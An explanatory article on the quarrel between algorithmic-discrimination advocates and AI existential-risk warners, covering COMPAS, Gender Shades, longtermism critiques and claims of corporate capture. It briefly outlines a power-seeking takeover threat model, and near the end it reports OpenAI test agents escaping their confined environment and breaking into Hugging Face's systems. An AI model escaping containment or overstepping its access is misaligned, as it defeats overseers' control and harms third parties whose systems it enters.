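# Algorithmic discrimination advocacy and the claim that AI existential-risk warnings serve corporate interests

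## Algorithmic discrimination, existential risk, and the groups that disagree about them

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system unjustifiably treats people of a protected group, such as a race or sex, worse than others, or produces worse results for them. Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically damages humanity's prospects. The groups that organise against these two problems mostly work in separate institutions, and since 2023 they have quarrelled in public. Many people who fight discrimination distrust the warnings about extinction. Some say the warnings draw attention away from people whom automated systems already harm. Others say that AI companies, or people who made fortunes in technology, pay for the warnings and profit from them.

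### How a system comes to discriminate

Suppose an employer wants software to sort job applications. It has files on past applicants that record whether managers interviewed or rejected each one. The managers interviewed 40% of the men and 20% of the women, though the two groups were equally qualified. The employer deletes the column for sex and trains a model to predict the managers' decisions from everything else. The remaining data still include details correlated with sex, such as a women's college, a career break, or years of part-time work. Applicants with these details were rejected more often, so training gives the details a negative weight. The usual test doesn't catch this bias because it measures how well the model predicts the same managers' decisions on past applications held back from training. The model mostly agrees with the managers, so the developer reports high accuracy.

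Now 200 men and 200 women apply, again equally qualified, and the model passes 80 of the men and 48 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 24%, a ratio of 0.6. In 1978 US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. To reach 0.8, the model would have to pass 64 women. The ratio is only a first check, though. If the job required a licence that fewer of the women held, 0.6 might be defensible. The example rules that out by assuming equal qualifications, but in real cases people usually dispute whether the applicants are equally qualified. Lending adds a further difficulty because a bank never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

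### COMPAS and Gender Shades

Two studies did most to turn this worry into a field. COMPAS is a commercial score, made by a company then called Northpointe, that rates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. In ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in 2016, reporters at the American investigative newsroom compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the next two years. Their measure of reoffending was a new arrest, so any unevenness in policing enters the results. Their counts give these figures:

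| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high risk | 59% | 35% |
| Rated medium or high, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those rated medium or high | 63% | 59% |

If a low rating is the favourable outcome, as an interview is in the hiring example, the rates are 41% and 65% and the ratio is 0.63. ProPublica's main complaint was that, among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been wrongly labelled higher-risk. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) recounts Northpointe's reply that a higher-risk label had about the same predictive value for both races, and both sides' figures were correct.

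A little algebra explains how. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool wrongly rates low, and PPV the share of higher-risk labels that prove correct. In a group of N people the tool correctly flags p(1 − FNR)N. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who did not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

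FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%, for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23%, for white defendants. If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate, the group with the higher base rate of reoffending must have the higher false positive rate. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) states the general result that equal predictive value and equal error rates are incompatible when base rates differ and the tool does not predict reoffending perfectly.

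*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) offers a partial solution. It keeps the COMPAS scores calibrated, so that a given score means the same risk in each group, and separately adjusts the high-or-low recommendation until error rates match. By the formula above, a "high risk" recommendation then carries a different chance of reoffending in each group. Someone has to decide which inequality to accept, and for a commercial product that may be the vendor.

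Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in the Broward files that ProPublica built to measure two-year reoffending. Many later studies reuse those files, and the percentages above deserve some caution because of the mistake. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) still finds unfairness. It applies three causal methods to the COMPAS data and estimates racial bias of between 12% and 19%. These estimates are more direct evidence of discrimination than a gap in error rates, provided the recorded variables capture the other relevant differences between defendants.

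In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women and never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. They also found a likely reason for the gap. In two standard collections of test faces, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so a system could score well while misclassifying nearly everyone with darker skin. Within seven months of the audit, all three companies had released new versions that made fewer errors on darker-skinned women.

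Police and border agencies mostly want algorithms that find a person in a database, which is a different task from guessing gender. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms for that job. NIST (2019) reported that they vary a great deal and that the most equitable also rank among the most accurate. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives examples of continuing variation from a search of border photographs. With one algorithm, false alarms were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for East European women, and with another they were 19 times as common for West African women. A third kept every group's false-alarm rate within a factor of three. Part of the largest gap comes from the database, which held more than three times as many East Asian as East European women and so offered more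 chances of a false match. But false-alarm rates differ between groups even with good photographs, and NIST blames training that neither used diverse faces nor aimed for equal rates.

### What the extinction warnings assert

Warnings of existential risk mostly concern systems more capable than those that score defendants or match faces. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) outlines the usual argument. As AI systems become more capable, they will act more as agents, taking long sequences of steps towards distant goals without human supervision. Developers cannot reliably specify those goals or ensure that training instils the intended ones. Gathering resources and power would help to achieve most goals, which puts such a system in conflict with people.

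The best-known public version of the existential-risk warning is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, released on 30 May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside "societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who all head frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable general systems). The academic computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, presented the concern as an addition to work on immediate risks such as misinformation.

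Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, disagreed. In a tweet that Goudarzi (2023) quoted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that day, she wrote that "AI bros" were pointing at a monster to distract everyone from their own practices, including data theft and the "scaling of biases".

### Who the groups are

Civil-rights organisations oppose discrimination in general, and automated systems are one of their many concerns. The NAACP, founded in 1909, litigates and campaigns on voting, schools, housing and policing. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights is a coalition of national organisations that lobbies the federal government on their shared positions.

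Algorithmic accountability groups specifically study and contest automated systems. Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League, which lists Gender Shades and a report on paying people who discover algorithmic harms among its work. AlgorithmWatch, in Berlin, investigates automated decisions and pushes for European rules. The AI Now Institute, in New York, studies the power of large technology companies.

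Digital rights groups treat the same systems as issues of privacy, surveillance and free expression. Fight for the Future runs online campaigns, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation goes to court.

Among existential-risk organisations, the Center for AI Safety does research as well as gathering signatures. The Future of Life Institute is best known for its March 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years on the theory of how to control advanced AI. It now mainly argues that, under present conditions, nobody should build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds humans across most kinds of mental work.

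News reports and opponents often call everyone on the discrimination side "civil-rights groups", which hides real differences in their aims. A more accurate algorithm addresses a complaint about unequal errors but not Fight for the Future's complaint about surveillance, because a face-recognition system that works equally well on everybody is a better tool for tracking everybody. These organisations also didn't share a common view of extinction. Some of the sharpest criticism in 2023 came from individual researchers such as the linguist Bender, and the NAACP's position can't be inferred from her tweets.

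*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists questions that cut across the "AI ethics" and "AI safety" camps into which commentators often sort people. These include how soon AI will do most paid work, whether concentrated corporate power is undemocratic, and whether openly released models are dangerous. A person can both fear uncontrollable AI and distrust the companies building it. The vocabulary is also contested. Bristow and colleagues point out that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a biased policing tool is not a safety matter for the people it misidentifies.

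### The Stochastic Parrots paper and Gebru's exit from Google

For one part of the field, the quarrel with AI companies began inside Google, before the extinction statement. Timnit Gebru, who had written Gender Shades with Buolamwini, co-led the company's ethical AI team. In 2020, she, Bender and others wrote a paper about the language models that were becoming central to Google's products.

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. The largest model they listed from 2019 had 8.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the largest from 2021 had 1.57 trillion. They objected to the energy used in training, citing an estimate that one elaborate training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. They argued that text scraped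 from the internet over-represents dominant views, including racist and misogynistic ones, and that there is too much of it to document properly. They worried that readers would see meaning in fluent output where there was none, and that the race for size drew research away from other approaches. Throughout the paper, they asked who benefits from these models and who is harmed, for example whether people in the Maldives, which rising seas threaten, should bear the environmental harm of models that nobody was building for their language, Dhivehi.

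According to Fast Company, Google managers wanted the paper withdrawn or the names of Google employees removed from it. Gebru refused, and on 2 December 2020 she announced that the company had forced her out. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, said he had accepted her resignation, but VentureBeat reported that Gebru said she never offered it. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports Dean's objections that the paper ignored relevant research, particularly on making models more efficient and less biased, and was submitted with only a day for internal review. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, replied that reviewers had always checked his own submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

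Whichever account of the resignation is right, managers at a company that sold language models had tried to keep its name off a critique of language models. Bender told MIT Technology Review that many leading experts on AI ethics worked at large technology firms because the money was there, and she feared a chilling effect on the rest. After that, many of Gebru's supporters saw biased data as the result of a deeper problem, the power to decide which risks researchers may study. Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to do such research outside the companies. When the heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed a warning about extinction in 2023, people who had followed the affair were ready to ask why executives were happy to discuss this risk.

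### Paid for, useful, or false

That question is fair, but the suspicion behind it usually combines three claims: that companies pay for the warnings, that companies benefit from them, and that the warnings are false. Any one of these can be true without the others. A professor with no industry funding might publish a warning that a company's lobbyist then quotes to a senator. The company benefits without having paid for the warning, and the lobbyist's use of it doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

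Records of grants, donations and payrolls can settle the claim about payment. The claim also has to be precise about who is paying, because a foundation whose donor made a fortune from a social network is not an AI company, even if the donor also holds shares in one.

To show that companies benefit from extinction warnings, a critic has to trace what the warnings lead to. Bristow and colleagues collect the suggested effects. The warnings can attract staff and investors by making a product seem immensely powerful, bring rules that only large firms can afford to follow, and distract legislators from copyright and surveillance by focusing them on hypothetical machines. Each effect is plausible, but any of them could fail to help companies in practice, for instance if frightened legislators restricted the companies themselves. In the tweet, Bender also alleges a motive. Evidence of benefit alone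 cannot establish that motive, because a sincere warning may be profitable too.

Whether the warnings are false depends on what AI systems will be able to do and whether anyone will be able to control them. A financial interest is a good reason to check an argument closely, but the check still has to examine the claims about AI. Some of the critics accept that whether the warnings are true is a separate question from who benefits from them. Bristow and colleagues report that these critics want people who warn of extinction to acknowledge that, whether or not the danger is real, such talk benefits technology companies and so helps to enable the harms those companies cause.

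## The case for putting present discrimination first

There would be a case for dealing with discrimination first even if every warning of extinction were sincere and no technology fortune had paid for any of them. It starts from a difference in evidence. In an August 2023 essay in Scientific American, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, wrote that the real threat from AI was wrongful arrests, spreading surveillance, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, not an imagined power to wipe out humanity. A wrongful arrest has a date, a victim and a police department that can change its procedures. People can also check whether a remedy worked, as they did when companies released new versions of their software after Gender Shades. Nobody can check a plan to prevent extinction that way, because if it failed, no one would be left to record the result.

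Discrimination is also easy to miss. In *AI Safety*, Deepak P. (2024), a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, describes a job applicant whom an AI system rejects for reasons that track race or gender. The software has no bug, and no one has hacked it. The applicant has to prove the discrimination, but the system may give no reason for its decision, leaving her without evidence. He worries that such a system could pass as "safe AI". Unlike a large accident, which attracts investigators unprompted, this kind of harm comes to light only if someone audits for it, and audits need staff and legal powers.

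This explains why discrimination deserves sustained work. Putting it ahead of extinction risk requires a further argument about how to treat a danger that may be enormous and that nobody can measure. AlgorithmWatch has made the most systematic attempt at such an argument.

### AlgorithmWatch on inevitability

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out the position of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They write that the group takes long-term risks seriously, including those from increasingly powerful models, and they accept that future people matter. But they object to how much attention goes to superintelligence and to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities. They also object to effective altruism, which tries to find by evidence and calculation how to do the most good, and to longtermism.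 They define longtermism as the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions, so that a change in the probability of extinction counts for more than a new hospital. They add that both schools have outsized resources, but their philosophical objections don't depend on that.

Loi and colleagues begin by criticizing technological determinism, the belief that technology advances along a fixed path whatever people decide. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimated that the effective cognitive labour of AI models was growing more than twentyfold a year, and argued that business could go on as usual only if the trends behind this growth stopped. Loi and colleagues object that such forecasts treat a possibility as a given. They argue that once everyone assumes AGI is coming,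 people debate only how to align it, meaning how to make its goals match human ones, and stop asking whether anyone should build it, under what constraints, and with whose water and electricity.

The objection is fair to only some of its targets. It applies to a company that presents AGI as inevitable while spending heavily to build it. It does not apply to MacAskill and Moorhouse, who forecast what will happen if present trends continue, which does not imply that nobody can stop those trends. Nor does it apply to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues against building superintelligence and so must believe that people have a choice.

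### The arithmetic of a very large future

The dispute over longtermism is easier to follow with an estimate of how many people might live in the future. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a 2000 paper about physics experiments that might destroy the Earth, puts the possible loss at 10¹⁷ lives, or 100 million billion. That is how many people would live over a billion years if the population stayed at ten billion and each person lived a century.

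Now imagine a government with money for one of two programmes. The extinction programme lowers the probability of human extinction by one in a billion. The hospital programme replaces a discriminatory triage system that would otherwise wrongly deny care to a million patients from a minority group, 10,000 of whom would die. Expected value means the size of each outcome multiplied by its probability:

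Extinction programme: 10¹⁷ × 10⁻⁹ = 100 million lives

Hospital programme: 10,000 × 1 = 10,000 lives

The extinction programme comes out ahead by ten thousand to one, although it will almost certainly change nothing. If the triage system were a thousand times deadlier, the extinction programme would still come out ahead by ten to one. This pattern alarms Loi and colleagues. They write that once a calculation includes nearly endless future generations, any concern with merely present consequences, including respect for the human rights of people now alive, can look unimportant.

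They call the result false precision. Suppose humanity has another thousand years instead of a billion. The future population falls to 10¹¹, the extinction programme saves 100 expected lives, and the hospital programme saves a hundred times as many. The ranking depends on a number nobody can observe. The probability is just as uncertain. Loi and colleagues distinguish a frequency, such as how often a coin lands heads, from the personal judgements researchers collect when they poll experts about something unprecedented. Expressing both as percentages hides this difference.

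Loi and colleagues also suspect that the method favours dangers with short, easily modelled causal chains. Human rights violations could erode democracy, eroded democracies could fail to cooperate, and states that can't cooperate could fail to deal with an existential threat. They think this longer path to collapse is about as plausible as the one through misaligned AI, and say that longtermists give it far less attention. They concede that establishing how common such biases are would take empirical research. If they are right, work against discrimination has some value even by longtermists' own calculation. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* likewise suggests that work on present concerns such as mass surveillance and military misuse could counter longer-term existential risks.

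Loi and colleagues call a different problem the illusion of neutrality. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, so a calculation that puts extinction at the top looks free of politics. But the comparison above included only the 10,000 deaths. It gave no weight to the other 990,000 patients whom the hospitals wrongly turned away, or to the fact that they were turned away more readily than others because of their group. An analyst could assign numbers to those wrongs, but choosing the numbers would then be most of the moral decision. Loi and colleagues argue that considerations such as dignity lose weight in these frameworks because they are hard to calculate with, not because anyone has refuted them.

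Their last objection would hold even if the numbers were perfect. They cite the philosopher Robert Nozick, who treated rights as side-constraints, meaning limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal, however good. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others, or even fifty. On this view, a government cannot excuse a discriminatory benefits system by pointing to lives it is saving elsewhere.

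This is a strong reply to anyone who would trade rights away. It is weaker as a rule for setting priorities, because side-constraints forbid certain actions but don't rank the permissible ones. A legislature that debates a catastrophic-risk bill before a bias-testing bill has not obviously violated anybody's rights. To conclude that discrimination comes first, Loi and colleagues need the further premise that governments owe people protection from discrimination.

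### Counting only people alive now

One reply to much of this doesn't depend on future generations. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a 1% chance of killing all of them amounts to 80 million expected deaths.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, turns the reply into economics. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head, which is about $85,000. Jones, an economist at Stanford, then allows for the possibility that the money achieves little. His condition for the best level of spending is

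s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. With deliberately low values of 0.01, 1% and 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so s is a little under 1.8% of income. In Jones's full model the baseline answer is 15.8% of GDP for a decade, and halving the risk brings it down to 8.3%. Future generations count for nothing in either figure. Spending stops being worthwhile mainly when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different model. Even with the probability of doom near 1%, at the bottom of the range of expert opinion, a planner acting for society would give up at least 10% of consumption every year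 to avoid it.

The present-lives argument makes a more modest claim than the longtermist one and requires stronger evidence. With 8 billion lives at stake instead of 10¹⁷, a programme that cuts extinction risk by one in a billion saves eight expected lives, far fewer than the hospital programme. To save 10,000 expected lives, it would have to cut the risk by 1.25 in a million. That would be easy if the risk is around 1% and safety work does any good, but impossible if the total risk is only one in a million.

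AlgorithmWatch's objection about near-endless future generations does not apply to the reply, which never mentions them. Loi and colleagues also conclude more broadly that near-term and long-term perspectives will stay "structurally at odds" while longtermists keep their methods. The reply undercuts that conclusion too, because a person can fear extinction for the sake of people now living without ever adopting those methods.

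The objection about false precision is partly right. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and AlgorithmWatch distrusts exactly this kind of survey of judgements. His baseline assumption that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk is even less certain, so he also tries values from 0 to 99%. But not knowing a probability is no reason to treat it as zero. A critic who dismisses the 80 million on these grounds has to be confident that the true risk is far below 1%, which is also a claim about something unprecedented.

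The objection to determinism still stands, and it applies directly to the economists' work. Jones assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks how much to spend on reducing the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* assumes, for its 10% figure, that nobody can halt development. Not building advanced AI might be the cheapest way to remove the risk, but neither calculation includes that option. In an earlier paper, Jones did ask whether the risk was worth running at all, and found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality, so a calculation that counts only living people doesn't always favour caution.

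The objections about neutrality and rights survive too, because 80 million is only a count of deaths and doesn't make discrimination permissible. But rights also protect people from reckless danger. Häggström (2025), a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The family refuses. Häggström then considers Sam Altman deciding whether to release a new model, GPT-5. Unlike Altman, the driver asks the people he would endanger. If no sum of benefits can justify discriminating against people, it is hard to see how promised cures and growth could justify a company's risking everyone's lives without their consent. The argument from rights therefore applies to both wrongs and is no reason to tackle either one first.

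### Buolamwini on slow death

Joy Buolamwini would question the count because it leaves out deaths that happen gradually. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist* (2023), an excerpt from her book *Unmasking AI*, she writes that "AI systems can kill us slowly." She borrows the idea of structural violence from the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who used it for harm that institutions do, without direct violence, by keeping people from meeting their basic needs. Examples include a clinical algorithm that rules a patient out of a life-saving transplant, a tenant-screening program that keeps a family from renting a home, and a résumé filter that shuts someone out of work. Buolamwini calls people harmed in these ways "excoded". She gives no estimate of how many die, and one would be hard to make, since doctors record the disease but not the software that delayed treatment.

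She also repurposes her opponents' term "x-risk", the usual shorthand for existential risk. When IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked her about superintelligent AI as a threat to the species, she answered that the x-risk that concerned her was the risk of being excoded. She also named lethal autonomous weapons. Using the term this way makes a moral point, because a patient who dies for lack of a transplant has lost everything. It also makes the disagreement harder to state, because answering a question about humanity's survival by talking about loan refusals leaves open whether the first danger is real.

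Buolamwini does address that elsewhere in the excerpt. She doesn't believe that AI systems by themselves pose an existential risk as superintelligent agents, and she argues that existing systems are more dangerous than hypothetical "sentient" ones because they are real. This is the weakest step in her case, because danger depends on how bad the possible outcome is as well as how certain it is. A gas leak can be more dangerous than a small fire that is already burning. The standard argument for existential risk also requires only a capable system that pursues badly specified goals, not a sentient one.

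Her argument about companies' conduct is better. She writes that companies that say they fear their products could end humanity could show they mean it by not releasing them. That argument holds whatever the probability of extinction, and anyone who sincerely fears extinction should welcome it. She is "not opposed to preventing the creation of fatal AI systems", and she supports a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. She also rejects the idea that a technology has to stay once it has arrived. In IEEE Spectrum, she gives the example of Facebook, which deleted a billion faceprints around the time it paid $650 million to settle allegations that it had collected face data without users' consent.

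### Human rights as the framework

International law already requires governments to protect people from discrimination, a premise that AlgorithmWatch's argument needs but leaves unstated. A group of human-rights advocates build their case on this duty in *Beyond AI Safety Narratives*, published by Just Security in 2024. They begin with who takes part in the debate, arguing that discussion of AI risk neglects the people AI systems will affect most, including migrants, disabled people, racialised groups and the poor. Meanwhile, many who signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause continued to develop AI or invest in it.

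The advocates would apply existing human-rights law to AI and see no need for new principles. The two main human-rights covenants already cover privacy, non-discrimination, free assembly, and economic and social rights. Under the advocates' approach, a city that wanted to run facial recognition in its public squares would need a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and would have to show that the restriction on people's rights was necessary and proportionate. The developer would have to assess the system's effects on human rights from design until after deployment. People harmed by the system would have somewhere to complain and a right to a remedy. The advocates cite a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024, which calls on states to stop using AI that cannot be operated in compliance with human-rights law. They also want to bar AI from areas of life where it is unwelcome,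 however well it works.

Unlike side-constraints alone, this ensures that a person wrongly flagged by the city's cameras is owed an answer, even if their claim doesn't outweigh the interests of 10¹⁷ future people. AlgorithmWatch is taking a similar approach in developing tools to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. These tools compare risks systematically but also make the limits of the comparison explicit.

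The advocates go further and call "AI safety", as people now use the term, a distraction from AI's unequal effects. Their framework doesn't need that claim, and it may do more to prevent catastrophe than they suggest. Remedies would be useless after extinction because nobody would be left to claim them, so the framework would have to rely entirely on advance assessment and prohibition. Although the advocates do not draw this conclusion, both could apply broadly. The covenant on civil and political rights protects the right to life, and a system that its developers cannot control is hard to operate in compliance with any law.

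### What civil-rights organisations work on

Civil-rights organisations in the United States mostly work on narrower questions. *Our Tech, Our Future*, a 2026 collection of seven essays from the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology, gives a fair picture of the range. The opinions are the contributors' own unless the collection says otherwise. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, writes about hiring, and Maria Town writes about disability. Michael Akinwumi covers the effect of data centers on housing and health, and John C. Yang covers surveillance by the immigration agency ICE and large technology companies. Juan Proaño writes about Latino civil rights, Damon Hewitt about why state law matters, and Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, the vice president who runs the center, about voting.

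Neither Montoya-Boyer's opening letter nor any of the seven titles mentions extinction, superintelligence or catastrophic risk. Burrows does complain that other topics crowd workers out of the conversation, but the topics she names are competition for profits and the race for global dominance, to which she says discussion of AI is "limited almost exclusively." She advises employers to know what task a tool is for, ask the vendor questions, evaluate the tool on the company's own data, and keep monitoring it after deployment.

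Two speakers came closer to the subject at the center's annual meeting in May 2026, in a conversation published in *The Fight for Civil Rights in the Age of AI* (Hendrix, 2026). Ruha Benjamin, a professor of African American studies at Princeton, said that many communities had already lived through the end of their worlds, and that others could learn from them. Montoya-Boyer declined to guess how soon a dystopia might arrive, and preferred to use "collective power now" so that nobody would reach the point of discussing an awful scenario five or fifty years away. She also wanted to ban domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

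Montoya-Boyer said the center has a staff of six. A group that small has priorities that depend a lot on what its staff know how to do, and experts on tenant screening can probably achieve more there than in the technical control of superintelligence. That is a sound reason for the center to concentrate on discrimination, but it isn't a reason for a legislature with thousands of staff to take up discrimination first.

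Their demands are specific enough for a legislature to act on. In July 2026 The Leadership Conference (2026) and its allies wrote to the House Democratic Commission on AI asking for mandatory bias testing, privacy protections, strong enforcement, and no federal override (preemption) of state law. They also asked Congress to write disparate-impact liability into statute. This would let a person challenge a practice that harms a protected group much more than others without proving that anyone intended the harm, which matters when a model made the decision, because a model has no intentions.

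This position is compatible with supporting some uses of AI. The Leadership Conference's *New Report Reveals* (2026) announced research concluding that AI could narrow the racial wealth gap if companies and lawmakers adopted safeguards, and would widen it otherwise. At the May meeting, Montoya-Boyer gave the example of home appraisal, where human valuers have long undervalued houses in Black neighbourhoods and some automated tools now do so less.

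## The case that existential-risk warnings serve AI companies

In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, a Democracy Now! interview broadcast on 1 October 2026, Timnit Gebru said that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should have been discussing "faulty, unreliable systems". She said they were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody would hold them "liable through existing laws". She thought the talk of existential risk was overblown and that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules or regulators to serve itself instead of the public. The Leadership Conference can ask Congress for bias testing without taking a position on why Altman talks about extinction.

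Together, the accusations in Gebru's answer and those from other critics describe six ways a warning could benefit the company. Each depends on different facts, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### Danger as advertising

When a chief executive says that his product might one day kill everyone, listeners conclude that it must be extraordinarily capable, so investors pay more for a share of it and managers elsewhere worry about competitors who already have it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made this point in a 2023 essay that The Wire republished: "Doomsaying is great marketing." In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna treat fears of an AI takeover as a symptom of this kind of hype. Bender said in KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that people who predict doom and people who predict paradise agree that AI is "imminent" and "inevitable",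 and differ only about the outcome.

The AI Now Institute extends the argument to people with nothing to sell. *The AGI Mythology*, a chapter in the institute's report on the industry, *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and West, 2025), compares the warnings to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. On this account, campaigners who describe AI as unstoppable help to sell it, whatever their intentions.

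Warnings about AI's dangers can work as advertising only if buyers treat danger as a sign of usefulness and the warnings attract more buyers than they frighten off. People accept that nuclear reactors are powerful, but fear of them has led to cancelled plants more often than to new customers. Sales or investment figures from before and after prominent warnings would be better evidence of this effect than its plausibility.

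### Rules that only large firms can afford

Alexander (2026), a blogger who thinks all the corporate-plot stories are false, says in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that regulatory capture is the most popular of them. In the usual version, a large company persuades legislators that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they respond by requiring licences, tests and security measures. Much of the cost is the same for every developer, so small rivals drop out and the large company gains their customers.

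Suppose that complying with an AI law costs $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.25% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million can't pay. If the excluded start-ups would have taken $200 million of the large company's annual profit, the law leaves the company $150 million better off. But if the law also delays its next model by three months and that costs $500 million, the company loses money. The claim that regulation benefits large companies therefore requires that compliance costs be mostly fixed, that small developers not be exempt, and that any restrictions cost the leading companies less than they gain from reduced competition. A law that covers only the very largest training runs would exempt small developers, so it wouldn't meet the second condition. The companies' lobbying record is better evidence than theory of which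 kind of law they want.

The accusation comes from more than one political side. In a September 2026 broadcast carried by TPT, a public television station in Minnesota, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar said that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, makes the same accusation against Anthropic.

Gebru appears to mean something different by "regulatory capture". Two days before her interview, Trump and technology executives including Musk and Amodei signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, according to *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026). Voluntary standards don't shut out competitors, because nobody has to follow them, but they serve the industry if they replace binding law. The phrase therefore covers two complaints, that rules are too heavy for small firms and that they are too light for large ones. A company could want heavy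 rules for its rivals and light ones for itself, but a critic needs separate evidence for each complaint.

### From present liability to future regulation

Employment, consumer-protection and negligence law already apply to companies that make or use AI. Warning of an unprecedented danger suggests that these laws are irrelevant and that a new regulator is needed first. Setting one up takes years, which gives existing authorities a reason to wait. *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of imminent AGI gives governments an excuse "to sit on their hands". In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) likewise ask why anyone should panic when existing laws are available. In their 2023 Scientific American essay, Bender and Hanna called the promises that AI companies had made to President Biden that summer "toothless" and said that the companies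 had hinted at apocalypse instead of emphasising real risks.

According to Calo, a company would rather discuss extinction because reducing errors, bias and surveillance takes staff and money, and shareholders dislike the expense. He predicted that action against extinction would amount to white papers, workshops led by speculative philosophers, and donations to sympathetic computer science labs, which he called "a pittance" by comparison. But the company saves money only as long as governments don't impose strict rules. A compulsory halt to training new models would cost a frontier company far more than a department of bias auditors.

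A rejected job applicant can sue under the same statute whether or not senators are discussing superintelligence. The debate harms her only if it has a concrete effect, such as leaving an agency without investigators or leading to a federal law that overrides the state law she would have used. Experiments can test the more general worry that attention to one risk reduces attention to another.

The warnings may even increase a company's legal exposure. In a negligence case, courts ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. An executive who has said publicly that the company's systems might escape control will find it hard to testify that such harm was unforeseeable.

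### Blaming the machine

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had built broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (Ringer, 2026), OpenAI was running routine tests on the agents in a confined environment. Some of the tests were too hard, and the agents found a way out. People at OpenAI had chosen the tests and built the environment that failed to contain the agents. Ringer, a computer scientist, argues that companies "launder responsibility to the tools they build" when they present such events as signs of what powerful machines may do of their own accord.

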